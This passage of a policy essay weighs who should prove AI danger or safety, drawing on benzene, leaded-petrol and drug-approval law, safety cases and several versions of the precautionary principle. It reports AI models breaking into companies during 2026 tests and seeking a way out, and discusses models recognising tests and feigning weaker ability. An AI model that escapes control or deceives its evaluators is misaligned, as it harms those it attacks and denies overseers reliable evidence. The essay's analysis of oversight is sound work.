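In his second essay, Amodei says the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed probability of catastrophe, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He believes we can make the risks very small with the right choices.

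He is right that 10 per cent isn't a property of AI in the way that one in six is a property of a die, because every answer to the AI Impacts survey includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. A careful lab can reasonably object if critics apply the average to its next model, since the average also covers what careless labs might build.

But his point helps the outsiders more than it helps the labs. If the chance of catastrophe were fixed, slowing down would only postpone the disaster, and asking anyone to be careful would be useless. Suppose instead that careful development carries a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and hurried development a 10 per cent chance. A lab that chooses to hurry then adds 640 million expected deaths, and people can reasonably demand that it be more careful.

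Amodei's "very small" is also a judgment about an event that has never happened, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply to it as much as to Hinton's 10 per cent. Amodei knows more than most people about how his company trains its models, but he also has a stronger motive than most to believe that it can do so safely. He also says that how dangerous AI will be depends partly on the choices of "the societies that govern it". If he is right, a legislature that leaves everything to the labs is also making a choice that affects the risk.

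## Who has to prove what: danger or safety

When evidence is as thin as it is for AI, the burden of proof can decide whether a lab may proceed. Suppose a lab can't show that its next system will stay under control, and the government can't show that it won't. On the same evidence, the training run goes ahead if the government has to prove danger and waits if the lab has to prove safety.

### Burden and standard

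A rule has to set both the burden of proof, which is who must prove the case, and the standard of proof, which is how much evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

People debating AI usually argue about who has the burden of proof, but the standard of proof can matter more. Suppose everyone agrees that a lab's safeguards have a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the standard is "more likely than not", the lab wins whether the government must prove that the safeguards will fail or the lab must prove that they will work. At that standard, moving the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced or there is none. At a standard of 99 per cent, whoever has the burden loses whenever the chance of failure is between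 1 and 99 per cent.

One way to choose a standard is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a run causes a catastrophe, L the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of stopping a run that would have been safe. By expected value, the run should stop if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is true when p is greater than C/(C + L). If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the lab should have to show that its chance is below about one in 1,000. The old saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies, by the same arithmetic, that a jury should be about 91 per cent sure. Extinction would be far more than 1,000 times as bad as a delay of a few weeks, so for a short pause the lab would have to meet a much stricter standard.

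### Proving a significant risk

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had cut the permitted amount in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence came from much heavier exposure. In a study of two factories, seven of 748 workers had died of leukaemia when researchers would have expected 1.4, but the air had at times contained hundreds of parts per million. OSHA had no direct evidence of deaths at 10 parts per million. It relied on a policy of presuming that no dose of a cancer-causing substance is safe, which left the industry to prove otherwise.

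The Court rejected the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk, because a safe workplace needn't be free of all risk. Three of them added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. Justice Stevens, writing for the three, said that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

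OSHA might have passed this test if it had tried. Industry witnesses calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA rejected the calculation and never decided whether that risk was significant. Workers waited seven years after the ruling for the limit of 1 part per million, which OSHA adopted in 1987 after estimating the danger.

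Under the Benzene rule, a regulator would have to show that a training run probably carried a significant risk before stopping it. That is much easier than showing that a catastrophe would probably happen, since even a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe could be significant. But the rule may still give a strange result. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a lab's method has a flaw which gives the run a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the run is otherwise harmless. The overall chance of extinction is 0.4 per cent, or 32 million expected deaths, but the regulator could lose because the flaw is probably absent. The regulator could instead argue that the 0.4 per cent is itself the significant risk, and Stevens might not have objected, since he agreed that deciding which risks are significant is largely a matter of policy.

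The evidence about AI also has a different gap from the evidence about benzene. Everyone accepted that benzene killed people at high doses, and the dispute was over low ones. AI has already caused small harms, and the dispute is over whether more capable systems would cause large ones. A regulator could find plenty of reputable scientists who think they might, but has no past cases of large harm to point to, as there were with benzene.

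### Acting before the harm is proven

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a regulator could act without proving that harm was probable. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives that "will endanger the public health". The EPA concluded that lead from car exhausts posed a significant risk, particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The court disagreed by five votes to four, pointing out that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it.

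They treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm could justify action, just as a large chance of lesser harm could. They did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but the agency couldn't act on "hunches or wild guesses". It could reason from trends, incomplete data and theory if it gave a rational justification.

The judges thought certainty might come only after the damage. Lead at ordinary levels could take a lifetime to do harm. Everyone had been exposed, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they couldn't ethically poison people to test its effects. If the EPA had waited for proof, the public would have kept breathing lead.

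Applied to a training run, this approach would let a regulator conclude from the break-ins of 2026 and the growth in models' abilities that a more capable system could do grave damage. A general sense that AI is sinister wouldn't be enough. A lab also couldn't avoid regulation by showing that its own run added little to the total danger. The manufacturers had wanted the EPA to consider lead from exhaust fumes separately from the lead people took in from food and paint. The judges compared this to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does by itself.

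Weaker evidence also justified a milder remedy. The D.C. Circuit noted that the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction in lead, not an outright ban. It cited an earlier case in which a mining company had put asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several communities with drinking water. The theory that swallowing the waste caused cancer was respectable but unproven, so that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop. This is a useful precedent for slowing AI development, but a gradual remedy works best when the harm builds up gradually, as lead poisoning does. It would be much less use against a single training run that could cause a catastrophe.

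The courts were interpreting different laws, so neither case settles who should bear the burden of proof in general. The three justices in the Benzene case acknowledged that Congress had required pesticide manufacturers to prove their products safe. Congress could require the same of AI labs.

### Permission before sale

American drug law shows how much the default matters when a regulator hasn't made a decision. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA, the agency that regulates medicines, blocked it within 60 days. A drug could therefore be approved because an official was too busy to act. Then thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, was linked to birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the FDA, had kept it off the US market, and in October 1962 Congress rewrote the law. Companies now had to provide substantial evidence that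 a drug worked, as well as proof that it was safe. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and nobody could sell the drug until the agency approved it.

A similar rule for AI would make a lab apply before a training run and wait for an answer. The lab would also have to show that the system was likely to do some good, which neither OSHA nor the EPA had to ask of the companies it regulated. This requirement would suit people who think that only a benefit to those exposed can justify putting them at risk. A lab could easily show that its existing models are useful, but would find it harder to show what the next one would add.

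Frontier AI development differs from drug approval in when a licence would be needed. The FDA approves a drug for sale after the company has made it and tested it on animals and volunteers. A dangerous drug can be stored safely until then, but several AI systems reached strangers' computers during testing. An AI lab would therefore have to get its licence at an earlier stage than a drug company does, when it has less evidence to offer.

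### Whether the burden belongs on the labs

The labs create the danger and expect to profit from it, so it seems unfair to make the people exposed to it responsible for finding out how large it is. Labs also hold most of the evidence, including how they trained a system and what it did in unpublished tests. If outsiders have to prove danger, a lab can better protect itself by not investigating its own system, since thorough research may only help its critics. Putting the burden on the lab gives it a reason to investigate, but also a reason to choose easy tests.

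The most important reason to make developers prove safety is that some mistakes are permanent. A government that wrongly stops a training run can allow it the next year. People may have died because of the delay, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Häggström therefore says developers must show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. His own account of testing suggests that waiting until just before deployment is too late, because testers have to use a model inside the company before anyone can judge it, and a model that is good at manipulating people may manipulate them.

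Labs can fairly reply that nobody can prove complete safety. Under OSHA's policy of treating no level of a carcinogen as proven safe, a company might have had to defend its use of any substance the agency classed as a carcinogen, and a government list of suspected workplace carcinogens had 2,415 entries. This is a reason to set a reasonable standard short of complete safety, as regulators do when they approve drugs with known side effects, but the lab could still have the burden of proving that it meets that standard.

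A lab also can't test a system it hasn't built, but it can build in small steps, testing each model before training a slightly more capable one. The results will be informative if abilities grow smoothly, and less so if they jump. A lab can also learn a lot without training new models. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong when developers build AI badly.

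The best argument for the labs is that a prohibition needs a justification too. In American administrative law, whoever proposes a rule ordinarily has the burden of proof. This protects people from officials who are mistaken or favouring a competitor.

A two-stage rule would keep some of that protection without leaving the whole burden on outsiders. Critics would first have to produce credible evidence of a grave danger. The lab would then have to show that its work was acceptably safe. British law treats workplace discrimination this way. An employee has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and then wins unless the employer shows that there was none. The break-ins, together with warnings from the people who build these systems, seem to meet the first requirement for frontier development. Anthropic accepted something close to the second in 2023, when it wrote that it should act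 as though AI safety might prove unsolvable unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

### What a lab could show in late 2026

OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case starts with a precise claim, for example that a model used only inside the company has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a mass-casualty disaster. It describes the system and the conditions of use, breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions, so a reader can look for the weakest step. Oil companies in British waters have had to submit safety cases since the 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

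The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious damage. Labs can rely on that argument less and less, as OpenAI found with Astra's hacking ability. Once a model has that ability, the lab must argue that its safeguards would stop the model from using it or that the model wouldn't try. The summer's break-ins count against both arguments, because models tried to break in and the safeguards didn't stop them.

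Labs also publish a system card with most new models, which describes the model's tests and their results. It usually supports a weaker conclusion than a safety case would. Testers may report that they found no dangerous ability, or that the safeguards held against the attacks they tried, without showing how likely a disaster still is. Häggström gives an early example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model as "probably not yet capable of" spreading and acquiring resources by itself and called for further research. OpenAI still released it. The judgment was reasonable for GPT-4, but "probably" would be much too low a standard for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

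In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, partly on the team preparing for systems smarter than people, ranks the evidence a developer might offer. From strongest to weakest, it is mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI; a theory precise enough to calculate the risk, as physicists can for nuclear reactions; a safety case that scientists broadly accept and experiments support; extensive testing that finds no dangerous abilities; and "vibes". Where the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptably dangerous to patch a bad behaviour without understanding its cause, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. The fixes OpenAI made during its September pause were worth making, but by Saunders's ranking they are weak evidence of safety unless the company also knows why its models look for a way out.

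Häggström doubts that testing can ever be enough. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. If a lab runs n independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If it ran 141,000 tests, as many as Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face break-in, and saw no failures, the rate could still be about one in 47,000. A model doing a million tasks a day might then fail about 21 times a day, and even this assumes that the tests resembled real use.

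Every technology is used in some conditions it was never tested in. Nobody tests an aircraft in every possible storm, but engineers understand why wings break, so they can work out what an untested storm would do to a wing. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does.

Häggström also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, perhaps by pretending to be less capable than it is. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model might deceive testers without anyone having intended it to. Häggström points out that OpenAI, in its 2025 safety framework, listed such underperformance as something it still hoped to develop tests for. He concludes that testing is circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless, because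 we can trust the results only if we already know that the model isn't deceiving us.

A model that breaks into a company during a test has shown that it can, whatever it was pretending. Tests can reveal danger but are poor evidence of safety, so they are more useful to a regulator who has to prove danger than to a lab that has to prove safety. The lab needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as records of what it did in ordinary use or an understanding of its internal workings.

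Saunders fears that nobody will understand advanced systems well enough to show that their risks are acceptable without counting their benefits. He would let a developer weigh benefits against risks if independent reviewers checked the case and it was as rigorous about the benefits as about the risks. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks wouldn't be enough, but that ten times might be, if the developer was confident that it hadn't made a tenfold error. That margin is sensible for ordinary risks, but a tenfold error is easy to make when the risk is extinction, and a lab that expects its next model to cure most diseases could justify almost any risk.

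### Evaluators inside the labs

The newest reply to these difficulties is to let outsiders see the evidence as the lab produces it. Amodei wants evaluators inside each lab to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished model and how the lab trained it. This partly answers the worry about deception, because someone who watches the training may notice that a lab has been rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes, which a test of the finished model could easily miss.

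Access to a company's internal data affects what outside evaluators can verify. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate the company's progress, but it had to rely on what OpenAI said about its own security fixes.

Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Supervisors at the US Federal Reserve found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. The supervisors had legal powers, while an evaluator invited by a lab can only report what it finds. Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and Saunders objected to OpenAI's early safety framework partly because the chief executive could overrule the company's own safety advisers.

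A government could require labs to give evaluators access on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop a training run. Even in the Benzene case, the three justices said that OSHA could order monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the legal limit, to check whether it had set the limit correctly. Evaluators could do similar monitoring at labs whose models nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. A lab that refused them access would have little basis for complaining that its critics had no proof.

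## What precautionary principles require, and whether they fit AI

People who think labs should have to prove their work safe often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its usual summary, "better safe than sorry", leaves open how much safety to seek and what to give up for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions. Their effects on an AI lab would range from minor inconvenience to closure.

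### Three parts that the versions share

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each specifies a kind of damage, a minimum of evidence that an activity could cause it, and a response that should follow if the damage would be grave enough and the evidence meets that minimum.

The two most quoted versions of the precautionary principle differ on these parts. One is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The other is the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists produced at a meeting in 1998.

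| | Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
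| Strength | Says only that uncertainty is no excuse | Demands action |

A government can comply with the Rio Declaration and still do nothing, as long as it has a reason other than uncertainty, such as cost. The Wingspread Statement doesn't allow that, and it also calls for an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected and considers every alternative, including not going ahead.

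If Rio applied to AI, a lab could no longer defeat a proposed rule by arguing that the danger is unproven, but it could still argue that the rule costs too much. Under Wingspread, the lab would have to show that its work was safe, and the public would take part in the decision.

Neither text sets a minimum level of evidence. Rio only forbids waiting for certainty, and almost anything could raise "threats of harm" in Wingspread's sense. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, writes that all scholars in the field seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility rather than a far-fetched fantasy. After the break-ins of 2026, it's hard to call a loss of control over AI a fantasy, but a realistic threat can still be very unlikely.

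The principle leaves the response just as open. "Precautionary measures" could mean placing outside evaluators in the labs or banning training, so asking governments to apply the precautionary principle to AI doesn't specify what they should do. The economist Alan Randall thinks we need less evidence to justify a remedy if it will teach us more about the threat. By that standard, outside evaluators are easy to justify, and so is a slowdown that researchers spend studying current models. A halt during which nobody learns anything needs much stronger evidence.

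### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the principle's best-known critic. He describes a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. But regulation creates possible risks too. A rule that delays an AI model might also delay a medicine the model would have helped to discover. The strong version would then forbid both regulating and not regulating. *Precautions & nature* likewise argues that the principle is incoherent in its strongest forms.

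Some official texts are nearly that strong. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, says that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Nobody fully understands the effects of any large AI model or of most new drugs.

Sunstein suspects that people overlook the contradiction because they notice only some of the risks. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, his explanation is that people tend to distrust new technology and to think natural things are safe, even though some, such as tobacco, are harmful. They also feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so a death caused by a new machine matters more to them than a death it would have prevented.

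Randall replies that the objection depends on two assumptions. One is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, whereas most versions apply only to severe dangers. The other is that acting and not acting are usually about equally risky, which the history of regulation suggests is false. For decades people cited the lack of proof as a reason not to act against asbestos, and waiting did far more harm than an early restriction would have done.

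His reply works well when a precaution has only modest downsides, but it works less well for AI, because opponents of a pause say that pausing could also lead to a catastrophe. If they are right, limiting the principle to severe dangers doesn't remove the contradiction. Whether they are right is an empirical question, so rewording the principle can't settle it.

Sunstein thinks that weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, avoid the contradiction only by being trivial, since nobody demands certainty before taking precautions. But labs and their defenders do argue that the danger is unproven, and asbestos companies used the same argument successfully for years. A rule that excludes this argument would change the debate, though it wouldn't decide whether a particular training run should go ahead.

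### Whether the principle contradicts itself

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tried to prove that no version can be a reasonable rule for decisions that may end in fatal outcomes. The more general of his two proofs combines a minimal form of precaution with three other conditions:

- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. This doesn't apply to negligible chances.
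- **Trade-offs.** If a change makes the best ordinary outcomes less likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** You can compare any two options, and if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.

Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four. Since the last three look reasonable, he rejects the first.

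Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the trade-off condition with a gamble that pays +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a 25 per cent chance. Lowering the chance of +10 to 15 per cent and raising the chance of +5 to 35 per cent makes the gamble worse. Lowering the chance of −10 to 15 per cent and raising the chance of −5 to 35 per cent makes up for this. The original and changed gambles are both worth zero on average, so someone who accepts trade-offs can regard them as equally good. But if −10, and only −10, means death, the changed gamble is much less likely to kill you. It is therefore better under the precautionary condition, which contradicts the judgement that the two are equally good.

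Boyer-Kassem's most important reply is that this contradiction is unsurprising. The idea behind precaution, as Peterson himself describes it, is that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if the possible benefits are enormous. The trade-off condition conflicts with this idea, so someone who accepts the precautionary principle can consistently reject the condition.

He also objects that Peterson's precautionary condition considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team must choose between two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the team, all from the possible explosion of one device. The second kills them if any of ten devices explodes, with each device adding 3 percentage points to the risk, for a total of 30 per cent. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 3 per cent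 is less than 10 per cent, even though that method is three times as dangerous. Any sensible version of precaution would add up the probabilities of all the fatal outcomes. This matters for AI because people fear several routes to catastrophe, including a model that escapes control and criminals who misuse one.

His remaining reply is that the proof works only if we can list the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when we can't. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, for example, nobody suspected they would damage the ozone layer.

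Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) continues the dispute with a version of the proof that doesn't require people to compare every pair of outcomes or probabilities and that drops Peterson's last two conditions. In this version, the precautionary condition conflicts with the very modest claim that in at least one case we may choose an option that is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe. Most people accept that claim. They think, for example, that a city may build a bridge that saves thousands of hours of travel, even though bridges occasionally collapse. A defender of precaution has to either deny the claim or limit the principle to some special class of catastrophe.

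*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows that allowing a few trade-offs creates further difficulties. Suppose a regulator allows them by ignoring any difference in catastrophic risk below 0.1 percentage points. A lab whose plan carries a 1 per cent risk could propose a slightly more profitable plan at 1.09 per cent, then another at 1.18 per cent, and so on. The regulator would prefer each plan to the one before it, but after ten steps the risk would be 1.9 per cent and the regulator would prefer the original plan to the latest one, so its preferences would be circular.

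Another way is to ignore catastrophic risk below a threshold. This avoids the circle, but risks that each fall below the threshold can add up, as Häggström warns about successive models. The regulator would therefore have to evaluate every policy and product together, which Stefánsson considers impossible.

Stefánsson says that defenders of precaution may use such results to decide which other principles they must give up. Peterson accepts that the principle could still limit which arguments people may use, or support reversing the burden of proof. A government can therefore ask a lab for a safety case without contradicting his proof. The proof counts only against someone who wants a single rule for choosing between stopping and continuing, and who also believes that great benefits can sometimes justify a greater risk of catastrophe.

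### What maximin recommends

The most common way to turn precaution into such a rule is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives invented values for continuing frontier development at its current pace and for slowing it.

| | Fast development is safe | Fast development ends in catastrophe | Slowing ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
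| Slow | 80 | 60 | −1,000 |

This comparison leaves out the last column for now. If fast development is safe, slowing loses a little because the benefits arrive later. If fast development would end in catastrophe, slowing gives researchers time to find and fix the flaw, an outcome worth 60. The worst outcome of continuing is −1,000 and the worst outcome of slowing is 60, so slowing is the maximin choice whether the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent or one in a million. By expected value, slowing is better only if the chance is above about 1.9 per cent.

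The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes a similar argument about climate change. Taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary wastes money, but failing to take precautions that turn out to be necessary may leave the planet almost uninhabitable. She thinks justice requires us to avoid the second mistake even when we can't say how likely it is, because the people it hurts would be so much worse off.

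The last column adds the possibility that slowing itself leads to disaster. A less careful builder might take the lead and lose control of its system, or a pandemic might kill billions because the AI that could have stopped it came too late. With this column included, continuing and slowing have the same worst outcome, −1,000, so maximin gives no reason to choose one over the other.

If we break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, the result depends on how many columns we use to describe the same possibilities. With the current columns, the second-worst outcomes are 100 for continuing and 60 for slowing, so continuing wins. But suppose we divide the middle column in two, one for a system that escapes and one for a system that criminals misuse. Continuing then has two outcomes of −1,000, which makes its second-worst outcome −1,000, so slowing wins.

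Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, does no better. Regret is the gap between a result and the best we could have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smaller. Some economists prefer it to maximin because it gives weight to lost benefits. In the first two columns the greatest regret is 1,060 for continuing and 20 for slowing, so the rule favours slowing. Adding the last column raises the figure for slowing to 1,100, so the rule narrowly favours continuing. But it would favour slowing again if we changed the 60 to 110. It seems absurd that a choice between two possible catastrophes should depend on such a small difference between good outcomes.

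A better way to break the tie is to ask which catastrophe is more likely. Peterson's precautionary condition relies on this comparison, which doesn't require numerical probabilities. If a careless rival is clearly less likely to cause a disaster during a short slowdown than a hurried lab is without the slowdown, the lab should slow down. People may reasonably disagree about which is more likely, but they can investigate it. They can also change the odds, since a slowdown that binds the rival too makes the rival less likely to cause a disaster.

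### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, and would do so even if the second had a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

Defenders have therefore looked for the situations in which such caution makes sense, and they increasingly limit the principle to catastrophes, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note. The most influential proposal comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Drawing on John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, Gardiner accepts the rule when three conditions hold:

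1. We have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.

He adds that we should count only realistic outcomes. His example of this kind of precaution is buying home insurance. The owner pays a premium she won't miss much to avoid a loss that would ruin her.

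AI meets the first condition if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, but better estimates could change that. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that we can't assign precise probabilities, so we should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know the odds. Only the second reason would still support slowing development if a lab could show that the chance of catastrophe was exactly one in 1,000.

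Extinction, as a worst outcome of continuing, meets the third condition. But Gardiner's rule also requires the worst outcome of slowing to be acceptable, and it isn't if slowing could end in extinction too. People who want to use the rule therefore have to show that the dangers of slowing are unrealistic, or choose a form of slowing that avoids them.

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. A homeowner doesn't much care about the holiday she could buy with her insurance premium. But if AI could cure most diseases, people dying of them would care enormously. If the value of continuing when it is safe rises from 100 to 10,000 in the table, while slowing stays at 80, continuing has the higher expected value unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 90 per cent. Slowing is still the maximin choice, but it looks much less like common sense.

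However, only the gain above what slowing would secure counts, not the whole value of AI. If slowing would deliver nearly all the same cures somewhat later and was worth 9,980, the break-even chance would fall back to about 1.9 per cent. The condition is very hard to meet for a permanent stop, which gives up everything AI might do, and much easier to meet for a delay of a few months. Even a short delay matters a great deal to someone who will die during it, so people in different situations could disagree about whether the condition holds.

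The economist Jonathan Aldred suggests instead that the condition holds when some outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it, however much we want the gain. Extinction is a good candidate, and on this reading someone could care deeply about cures and still choose maximin. But the reading assumes that no gain could justify risking extinction, which a lab is most likely to deny. Many seriously ill people would accept some risk of death for a cure, and a lab could reply that humanity might reasonably do the same.

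Other critics doubt that maximin is needed at all. Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's rule leads to the same choice as treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value. In the first two columns of the original table, equal probabilities make continuing worth −450 and slowing worth 70, which favours slowing. But few people believe that the next model has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure depends on the number of columns, and it would change if we added a third. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for one rule and argues that a set of precautionary practices from navigation fits our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle. A set of practices may suit AI too, since a lab can combine slower training with outside inspection and better security.

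Stewart discusses an approach that avoids the second condition. It weighs gains against losses before applying caution. We begin with every probability that the evidence allows and keep each option that has the highest expected value on at least one of them. If more than one option remains, we can choose between them with a cautious rule such as maximin. In the first two columns, continuing is best if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1.9 per cent, and slowing is best above that. Experts' estimates range from below 0.01 per cent to over 99 per cent, so both options remain, and maximin then favours slowing. A lab could avoid this result by showing that every reasonable estimate is below the break-even point. This seems the fairest way to use maximin for AI, because vast benefits would raise the break-even point and could rule out slowing before maximin is applied. But this approach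 also does not settle the choice if slowing could end equally badly.

### Steel's tests of consistency and proportion

The philosopher Daniel Steel builds his version from the Rio Declaration's claim that uncertainty is no reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. To apply it to a case, we fill in Manson's three parts and check them against one another. The precaution must pass two tests, which Steel together calls proportionality. The first, consistency, requires that the same version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution. The second, efficiency, requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

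Steel also explains how to decide how much evidence to require. We first choose the level of safety we want, and count any failure to reach it as harm. Then we choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. This prevents both the paralysis that Sunstein described and the opposite mistake of demanding so much proof that nobody ever acts.

One version of the precautionary principle restricts any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a catastrophe. Frontier development qualifies, but a permanent stop in the United States alone might too, since a less careful foreign lab could plausibly take the lead and cause a disaster. If so, this version would rule out its own precaution and fail the consistency test. We could instead require evidence that some step towards catastrophe has already happened. The break-ins by AI agents are such evidence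 against frontier development. Critics of a pause would need comparable evidence, for example that foreign labs are close behind and take less care. A slowdown that binds every leading lab would pass the consistency test more easily.

Efficiency then favours the least burdensome measure that would provide the desired safety. If evaluators and better security would be enough, Steel's principle doesn't support a pause, but if they wouldn't, their lighter burden is irrelevant. For frontier AI, both tests therefore depend on what rivals would do and how well the milder measures work, which are disputed. Steel's version can't settle these disputes, but unlike "better safe than sorry", it gives the two sides specific claims to test.

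Steel also has a historical argument for leaning towards precaution. Reviews of environmental and health policy have found many cases in which governments acted too late and people suffered for it. Steel examined the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that often there had been no regulation. When governments had regulated, the rules were usually limited and easy to reverse. In one case, the American government had only required a warning label on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener. He thinks this pattern arises because the people who profit from an activity now tend to have more political influence than those it may harm later.

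The explanation fits AI well, because the labs are rich and most of the people at risk have no say. But past mistakes that did little harm are a guide only to precautions that impose small burdens. Evaluators in a lab are like a warning label because a government could easily remove them next year. A ten-year pause would be unlike almost everything in Steel's history, so we can't infer from saccharin that a mistaken pause would do little harm.

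### Keeping the principle for ruin

The former trader Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues proposed a different restriction in 2014. They would apply the principle only where damage could spread through a whole system and cause ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. LSE's *Risky Business* praises the proposal for separating systemic, global risks from local, non-catastrophic ones, which ordinary risk management can handle.

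Their reason is that averages mislead when ruin is possible. Suppose a gambler stakes everything he has on a bet with a 90 per cent chance of doubling his money and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all. If he does this 20 times, his expected wealth is more than 127,000 times what he started with, but he has an 88 per cent chance of going bankrupt. The average is high only because a few lucky gamblers would win a fortune, and humanity can't share the winnings of other humanities that took the same risk and survived.

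Taleb and his colleagues wouldn't apply the principle to nuclear power stations, because they regard accidents there as local, but they would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and spread. Where the principle applies, anyone who wants to go ahead must show with near-certainty that the activity is safe. Many biologists think the crop example discredits the approach, since decades of use have produced no sign of global ruin and it's hard to say how the crops would cause it. So even a principle restricted to systemic ruin needs a minimum standard of evidence, or it would forbid harmless things that happen to spread.

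Human extinction is ruin by any definition, but people disagree about whether frontier development could plausibly cause it or only local harm. The break-ins of 2026 were local, and the companies recovered. The damage from a model that could copy itself across the internet faster than anyone could remove it would spread beyond the lab and its customers. On this approach, governments should handle most complaints about AI, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, in the ordinary way and demand near-certainty of safety only for systems that can spread and act by themselves.

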